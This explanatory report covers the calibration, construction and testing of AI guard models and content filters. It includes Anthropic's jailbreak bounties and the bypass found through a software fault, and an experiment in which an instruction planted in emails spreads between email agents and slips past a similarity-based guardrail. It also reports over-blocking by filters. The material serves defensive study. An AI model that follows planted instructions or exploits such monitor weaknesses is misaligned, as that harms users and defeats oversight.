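The correction changes none of the models' verdicts. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so it stays the same, and the scores keep their order, so none of them crosses 0.50. Llama still flags 85% of harmless items. But far fewer cases will now pass a cut-off of 0.95 for acting without review. Gemma's raw score would have to be about 0.99999999 to pass it after the correction.

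Liu and colleagues had much less success with the same method. They fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others, because a company often has no labelled sample of the traffic it will face. Llama Guard's average error on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which measures how much a guard favours one label over another when the input is empty and corrects for it. It improved five of six guards on prompts but made seven of nine worse on replies.

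The samples probably explain the difference. Hu's two halves came from the same mixture of items, so the large improvement is roughly what a company could expect if it labelled some of its own traffic. The company's sample would still need a realistic share of harmful cases, because the right probability for a given score depends on how common harmful cases are, and half of Hu's sample was harmful.

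Temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which a model's confidence scores rank its answers, so it can't help a company choose which cases to send to a person. That choice depends on how well low scores pick out the wrong answers. Sending the least confident half of the items to review cut Gemma's error rate from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident about many of the harmful items it missed.

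### Which moderator is cheapest?

Hu compares the models using the average-cost formula from the discussion of prevalence, but counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as a multiple of that. In 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, Gemma would raise about 258 false alarms and miss about 4 harmful messages, while OLMo would raise about 93 and miss 27. The table gives the total costs.

| | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 |
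|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 296 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 364 |
| Flag nothing | 50 | 500 |

OLMo's errors do less total harm than Gemma's when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The order reverses when a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm, so at ten times as bad, Gemma's errors do less harm.

Hu's conclusion that OLMo is the model to prefer when harmful content is rare is doubtful, because the comparison leaves out the option of having no moderator. At 5% prevalence, flagging nothing does less harm overall than using OLMo until a miss is about 4.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and by then Qwen2.5-32B already does less harm than OLMo. By these average rates, OLMo is not the best choice at any ratio.

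The error rates also depend on the prompt. In the main test, answer A meant "flag" and answer B meant "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters for four models on three of the benchmarks. On the moral judgements, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while Gemma's false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 4% and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. The swap reversed which of the two models in the cost table raised more false alarms and which missed more, so a developer should measure error rates with the exact prompt that the product will use.

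The main results cover only English text, single exchanges and yes-or-no verdicts, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Hu ran two small OpenAI models on the same items for reference. The newer one, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. Its token probabilities are hidden, so Hu couldn't calculate the main calibration measure for it.

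### Frontier models

The best recent evidence on the largest commercial models concerns stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. A quarter of the questions were about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Others asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, or required calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer.

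The models were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 if wrong and 0.01 if right. A model gets the best expected score by stating its actual estimate of the probability. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

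Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at its low setting. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It was newer than most of the others, and nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

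The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but still scores badly, so a model can earn a good (low) score partly by getting more answers right. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. In the shop, that would mean a few unnecessary reviews, which is usually the less serious mistake. But 200 questions and one volunteer are too few to compare models with people reliably, and a model whose confidence is sensible on questions about kiosks may be less so when it judges cracked kettles.

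### Stating the threshold in the question

In the systems described so far, the model produces a score and something outside it applies the threshold. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model the threshold instead. They argue that models make up answers partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

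OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a test of factual questions. On that test, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't get a question right. Applied to these results, that measure separates the models better, at about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

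Under the proposal, each question comes with a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t, so the break-even point is t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds. This scoring rule is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. The shop's cut-off of 0.95 corresponds to a penalty of 19 points.

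Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because no single way of answering is best for every hidden penalty. With the penalty stated, a model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check it by comparing answers at different penalties, without asking the model for a probability. They concede that the choice of penalties would be somewhat arbitrary and that the scheme treats a small slip and a dangerous falsehood alike.

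The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four declined more questions as the target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The models did better at every penalty when they produced two answers and declined if the two disagreed, but this lowered their scores on ordinary accuracy, with no stated penalty.

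Smaller models seem to barely use the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, one model's decisions contradicted the rule on up to 40% of questions, for example by declining a question at 0.5 and answering it at 0.9.

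Moon gave the models the probability of being right, to test whether their only problem was not knowing it. The model saw a candidate answer, its chance of being correct and the scoring rule, and had to give the answer or abstain. At a 70% chance, for example, it should answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

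*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, predicted when it would decline a multiple-choice question far better than the question's difficulty did. The model seems to have its own confidence cut-off, which instructions only partly change. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

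Training might make models follow the confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for this and notes that an earlier attempt didn't make models behave differently at different targets. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, but it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

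For now it seems safer to have software outside the model compare its confidence with the threshold t. Moon also tested this approach, asking each model in a fresh chat whether its own answer was correct and recalibrating the resulting probability on labelled questions. With this method, raising t can never increase the number of questions answered. At t = 0.5 it clearly beat letting the models decide for themselves with the "I abstain" line, but the recalibration used labels from the test questions themselves. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the software did worse than the models at t = 0.75.

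## How are filters for harmful content built, and what do they block by mistake?

To build a guard model, developers write a policy for what it should detect, turn the policy into labelled examples and train the model on them. They also pick a threshold and choose which part of the conversation the filter checks. A mistake at any of these steps can make the filter block harmless messages.

### From a policy to a filter

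Suppose the online shop also sells cleaning products. Its policy might ban instructions for making toxic gas but allow safety advice, such as telling a customer which cleaners never to mix. The filter has to distinguish between two kinds of message that use mostly the same words.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares how four moderation systems express their policies. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 defined hazard categories from a public standard. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it. The model reports only whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, without naming a category. Google's ShieldGemma reads the policy as part of its prompt, so a developer can inspect and edit it. OpenAI's moderation service defines its categories and returns a score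 for each, but doesn't show the score at which content counts as a violation.

The developer next needs messages labelled harmful or harmless. People can label real messages, or a language model can write examples based on the policy. Harmless messages that look suspicious are especially useful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector that triggers refusals fired on 78% of harmless requests presented in the style of an attack. After the researchers added difficult harmless cases to its training data, the figure fell to 0%.

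The guard model learns to predict the labels during training, and the developer sets the threshold using examples the model hasn't seen. The filter can read the customer's message, the agent's reply or both. If it reads only the message, it can stop a request before the agent writes anything, but it has to predict what the agent would say. If it reads the finished reply, it doesn't need to make that prediction, but the customer has to wait until the reply is complete. A streaming filter reads the reply as the agent writes it and can cut it off midway, but it has to classify unfinished text.

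### Llama Guard and its successors

Meta released Llama Guard, an early guard model, in 2023. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta made it by further training its general-purpose model Llama-2-7B. Meta replaced it with Llama Guard 2 and 3 in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025, and other developers released guards trained on far more data. A comparison of guard models in *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for the original Llama Guard, 514,617 for NemotronGuard (2025) and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026). NemotronGuard and YuFeng-XGuard both let a developer define new categories of risk, and YuFeng-XGuard also explains its verdicts.

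Large general-purpose models can do the same job. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tested how well models could judge whether recorded runs of two agent systems were safe. Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 3 but worse than Qwen3.5-397B, a general-purpose model about 33 times its size. Running a model that large on every message would be expensive.

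### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of a filter designed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy, called a constitution, is a list of rules in ordinary language that names both harmful and harmless topics. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful, and high-school chemistry and the chemistry of baking as harmless.

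A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and replies for each topic. The team removed its refusals, translated and paraphrased the remaining replies to produce more examples, and added harmless text from contractors. They then trained two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as it streams, estimating at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The reply stops if that estimate passes the threshold.

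Since the system can't take back a decision to stop, what matters is the highest estimate so far. Training on the highest estimate alone was unstable, so the team phased it in:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the estimate at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. In a test on 10,000 replies to attack prompts, the two classifiers blocked 96.7%. By the team's count, the output classifier stopped 117 of the blocked replies only after harmful information had appeared.

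The team set the thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A classifier that learns not to flag harmless chemistry raises fewer false alarms, so it can use a lower threshold for everything else and stay within the limits. Adding the harmless topics to the training data improved attack detection by over 40%.

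Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an approach that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 took an active part, and together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

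The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, a rate no company could impose on its customers. The figures for refusals and computation that made the paper well known come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. But nobody had paid people to attack this version, so the human red-teaming result and the low refusal rate come from different systems. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

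### Judging the whole exchange

The meaning of a reply can depend on the question. "Yes, twice that amount is fine" could be about sugar in tea or a dangerous drug, and a classifier that reads only the reply can't tell which. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this weakness in the earlier design. The researchers replaced that design's two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then rereads the conversation as the reply grows. It used about 50% more compute than their version of the earlier design because a larger model had to read the replies.

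They rebuilt the system twice more to reduce its cost, and offered people money to attack each version. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Found per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Relative computation |
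|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

### A cheap check before a costly one

In a cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first threshold can be low. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first check takes 1 unit of compute and the second takes 3, the average exchange takes 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving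 had to come from there.

The final version therefore uses a linear probe, which multiplies each of the numbers the guarded model already computes while writing (its activations) by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the paper's example, which uses Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

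Training the probe was difficult because the labels describe complete exchanges. Two replies can open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe's harm score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the harmless opening had little effect on training. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering the probe.

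The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the final score gave the probe and the classifier nearly equal weight. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, but if attacks are rare, most of the flags were false alarms.

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, and the saving is about 29-fold relative to the separate input and output classifiers. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper contrasts 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure was an increase in refusals, measured for a different system on a different sample. Compared with the team's own version of the earlier design, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate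 designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The vulnerability counts are also too small to show that the final system is the safest of the four. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would find an average of 1.75 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one is not unusual. At the oldest system's rate, they would find an average of 3.7, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The team had also changed the payments and half of the questions between the second and third versions. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The new design is probably harder to break than the old one, but the evidence that it needs less computing is much stronger.

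### When do two filters beat one?

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, and either can block a message by itself. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose two filters, A and B, each miss 10% of harmful messages, and a message gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If B misses exactly the messages that A misses, the pair still misses 10%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If half of each filter's misses involve a kind of harm that neither policy covers, at least 5% of harmful messages will get past both, and adding more filters with the same gap won't bring the rate below 5%.

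A cascade, by contrast, blocks a message only if both stages flag it. In this table, each filter also has an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | Errors | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | Independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Either filter can block | Identical | 10% | 1% |
| Both must flag | Independent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both must flag | Identical | 10% | 1% |

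Adding a filter that can block by itself reduces misses but causes more false alarms, while a cascade does the opposite. To limit the cascade's extra misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

Their data also suggest that filters of different kinds are less likely to make the same mistakes than filters of the same kind. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needs almost no extra computation.

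*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between guard models with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.604 with each other, while Llama Guard scored 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard might therefore catch more of what either model misses, which would make it the more useful second layer. Kappa covers right verdicts as well as wrong ones, however, so the low scores could simply mean that Llama Guard is less accurate or follows a different policy. The paper also found that four filters for cleaning training data shared a gap. They missed material that Llama Guard flagged, and about 69% of those flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four is built to detect.

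Sharma and colleagues tested their two classifiers on a sample of prompts from the human attacks. With only Claude's own safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But multiplying the layers' miss rates on ordinary test data doesn't reliably predict how often an attacker will succeed. Attackers keep whatever works, so their attempts will tend to concentrate on weaknesses that the layers share.

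### What filters block by mistake

Researchers began testing systematically for over-blocking with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). A filter that reacts to single words can wrongly block a safe prompt, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

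Developers of new guards now often report such a test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports fewer false alarms for its guard than for an earlier one that writes out its reasoning. Results depend heavily on which harmless messages the developer picks. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), Llama Guard and a newer safeguard were both right 98% of the time on everyday writing and knowledge questions, while a third filter was right 88% of the time. Even a 2% error rate on everyday questions would, in live use, be 40 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged.

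Filters block specialists far more often than the average user. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. In a test on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused in general traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But the probe in the 2026 system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and a system that refuses only 0.05% of requests across all users could still interrupt a toxicologist frequently.

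### Dialects and identity terms

False alarms also affect people who aren't asking about anything dangerous, some more than others. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They blocked too many replies that argued against hate speech and missed too much hatred expressed without slurs. Two of the six general-purpose models in Hu's test made a similar mistake when they flagged the harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents.

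Kim, Choi and Kim studied image-generator filters in *Not Safe for All* (2026). They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects of English and compared how the filters treated each version. One prompt described a photograph of an unmade bed. NSFW-T, a small open-source filter from 2022 with a threshold of 0.5, scored it 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American Vernacular English. Of the harmless prompts, it flagged 15.6% in standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English.

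OpenAI's moderation service had the opposite problem. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in standard English, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones. It caught even fewer in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%). Applying the same correction for dialect to both filters, such as a higher threshold, would therefore improve one and make the other worse.

No dialect speakers wrote the prompts, so the translations could have caused the gap. Kim and colleagues translated them back into standard English and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity. They also tested random typing errors that changed the text as much as the dialect translations did, and these affected the filters differently. Retraining NSFW-T's underlying model on equal shares of all six varieties reduced the gap. Most of the benefit came from showing the model the rarer dialects more often,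 which a developer can do even with few examples.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to filter because whether the word is abusive depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang tested filters on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the community that the slur targets. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed. WildGuard flagged all of these and nearly all the abusive posts. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, which may explain part of the failure, but the other systems did poorly too. Agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on the kappa scale, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, it was below zero for nearly every system.

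Chance and Chang then changed ShieldGemma's policy by adding a statement to its prompt that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for abusive ones, so it would block fewer harmless posts but also miss more abuse. Raising the threshold would have had mostly the same effect. They couldn't try this with Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard because their setup for those models had no policy text to edit.

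### Answering with a weaker model

A filter can do less damage to harmless users if flagged requests aren't refused. Anthropic, for example, falls back from Claude Opus 5.5 to the weaker Opus 5, so a toxicologist whose question is flagged still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

The threshold should also be lower when false alarms do less harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. If getting the weaker model's answer is only a fifth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the threshold falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 99), or about 0.002. The filter would then catch more harmful requests, but more harmless users would get the weaker model.

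This calculation assumes that the weaker model can't give the harmful help either, so the company needs to test that model on the same dangerous questions. It also needs to tell users about the switch, as Anthropic does, because a researcher who doesn't know about it may trust the weaker model's answer as much as the stronger one's.

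## What can a test of a guardrail prove?

A test measures a guardrail's error rates on the cases the testers included. The online shop wants to know the error rates on messages its customers haven't sent yet. How well the test predicts those rates depends on how the testers chose the cases and what they counted as an error.

### What a sound test needs

The test needs both harmful and harmless cases, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on harmful cases alone. Some of the harmless cases should be difficult. For the shop's filter against toxic-gas instructions, "which cleaners should I never mix?" is a better test case than "where is my kettle?"

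A written policy has to define the right answer for each test case. If a customer asks how strong the fumes from a drain cleaner are, one grader may read the question as a request for safety advice and another may read it as a step towards making toxic gas. Without a rule, the same flag could count as a catch or a false alarm.

The guard model must not have trained on the test cases, or the test will partly measure what it memorized. The testers also have to fix the threshold beforehand. If they try 50 thresholds on the test cases and report the best one, it will probably do worse on new cases because it was fitted to the old ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold on one set of data and tested it on sets with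 different distributions, including prompts much longer than those in training. Filters trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which a test on more short prompts would not have revealed.

A test should also run the whole pipeline. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the software fault in Anthropic's bounty programme that let flagged text through. To test refunds, the shop should send in a customer's message and check whether any money moved.

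### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers send n independent harmful messages and the filter catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

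p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the limit is 3/300, so the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses under 1% of messages like those in the test. If the true miss rate were 1% or more, 300 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

Short tests support very little, so claims that errors are rare need long tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no wrongly admitted components out of 20 and gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate. (The rule of three gives 15% because it is less accurate for small samples.) To support the claim that a filter flags under 0.05% of harmless messages, testers would need to run it on 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

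One miss in n trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If a filter misses one message in 300, the testers can conclude only that its miss rate is under about 1.6%. They would need roughly 470 trials with only one miss to bring the limit back down to about 1%. They can't repair the filter and retest it on the same 300 messages, because those messages influenced the repair.

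The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the filter always treats the ten runs alike, the testers effectively have 30 trials, not 300, and the limit is about 10%. Usually the runs agree only partly. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5.5%. Repeats show how much a model's behaviour varies on one case, but the testers would do better to write more scenarios if they want to make a claim about miss rates.

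### Cases built from written policies

Many guardrail tests use categories of harm that the testers devised themselves. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead derives its categories from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and code generation. A software agent collected the documents, and the language model GPT-4o extracted the prohibitions, split up compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the results into over 400 categories of risk. Models with little or no safety training then wrote messages that break a given rule, and a model was then prompted for the smallest edit that would make each message harmless. The benchmark has over 100,000 cases, about half of them harmless, and the two messages in a pair can be very similar.

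Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on it. This table shows the share of harmful cases that five of them caught.

| Guard | Social media messaging | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82% | 86% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 29% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 44% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

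The differences between columns matter as much as those between rows. Llama Guard 4 might be a tolerable choice for a security forum and a poor one for a programming assistant. Azure's zero in finance may only mean that Microsoft's policy doesn't cover financial misconduct, but a bank that relied on it would still be unprotected. Scores also differ between categories within a domain. On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Newer versions of a guard can also do worse on common harms. Llama Guard's average F1 on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 in version 1 to 0.605 in version 4, but its score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4.

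The paper's main table reports F1 and recall (the share of harmful cases caught) rather than accuracy. F1 doesn't count the harmless messages that a guard correctly lets through. On a set that is half harmful, a guard that flagged every message would catch all the harm, and half of its flags would be right, giving it an F1 of 0.667. None of the 19 guards scored that high in code generation, and only four did in law. A guard that flagged everything would be unusable, yet it would have had the highest F1 in code generation, so readers need the false-alarm rate to tell it from a good one.

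F1 also misleads in a comparison of guard sizes. Kang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, 0.485 against 0.423, and concluded that larger guards aren't always better. But F1 and recall can be used to calculate precision, the share of a guard's flags that were right. The smaller version's precision is about 48% to 50% in every column of their results, about what random flagging would achieve on a set where half the cases are harmful. The larger version caught 70% of the harmful cybersecurity cases, and about 98% of its flags there were right.

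Two other results are easy to misread. Kang and colleagues use "conservative bias" to mean that the guards block too little, though the term sounds like over-blocking. On social media, the guards caught only 47.9% of the harmful cases on average. They also report how often disguising a harmful message got it past a guard, from 19.8% of the time for WildGuard to 92.8% for the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. Those rates cover only messages that all five guards in that comparison had caught undisguised, so they don't measure how often a guard misses harm overall.

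Language models wrote the cases, and most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. The shop could still use the method by generating matched pairs from each rule in its own policy.

### Resemblance and effect

A test can measure the wrong thing even with clean data and a threshold fixed in advance. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examines DonkeyRail, a public guardrail against planted instructions that spread between AI agents through their emails. DonkeyRail uses three standard measures of overlap in wording to compare an agent's reply with the ten emails the agent has read, on the assumption that a reply that passes on a planted instruction will resemble the email it came from.

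Xiao built a relay of three email agents. The first agent read nine ordinary emails and one with a planted instruction to do a small sum with the ticket number in the incoming message and pass the instruction on. The sum was harmless, but the user hadn't asked for it. Each later agent received the previous agent's reply and a new ticket number. Xiao counted the first reply as functional if both later agents did the sum correctly with their own numbers, so copying an old answer wasn't enough. The planted instruction had 72 variants, made from 12 framings in six forms each, such as a paraphrase or a different format.

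For each of two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, Xiao collected 192 harmless replies to set the threshold and another 192 to test it. A quarter of the replies were plain acknowledgements and a quarter were paraphrases. In the other half, the user had asked the agent to quote an earlier email or reuse it as a template. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score in the first batch, so that at most three of those replies, or under 2%, could trigger an alert. None did, because the four highest scores were tied.

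| Threshold | Functional replies caught (Luna) | Harmless replies flagged (Luna) | Harmless replies flagged (Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |
| Set on harmless replies | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

Only 19 of Luna's 72 replies were functional, and recall is the share of those 19 that DonkeyRail caught. Sol never followed the planted instruction, so its runs don't measure recall.

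The stricter threshold lost nearly all the catches and still missed its false-alarm target, with rates of 7.8% for Luna and 35.9% for Sol. The test replies came from new request templates and new email formats. In an earlier experiment, where the two batches shared templates, a threshold set the same way raised no false alarms on the second batch, but it also caught none of 13 functional replies.

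DonkeyRail's false alarms show why a reply's resemblance to an email is a poor measure of its effect. At the default threshold, it flagged none of the plain acknowledgements, but it flagged every reply that quoted or reused the whole email at the user's request, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol, because doing that task properly produces as much overlap as possible. One functional reply scored only 0.013 because it kept the procedure but changed the wording. When Xiao deleted the required action from a sample instruction, the result still scored 0.94 out of 1 on one of the overlap measures.

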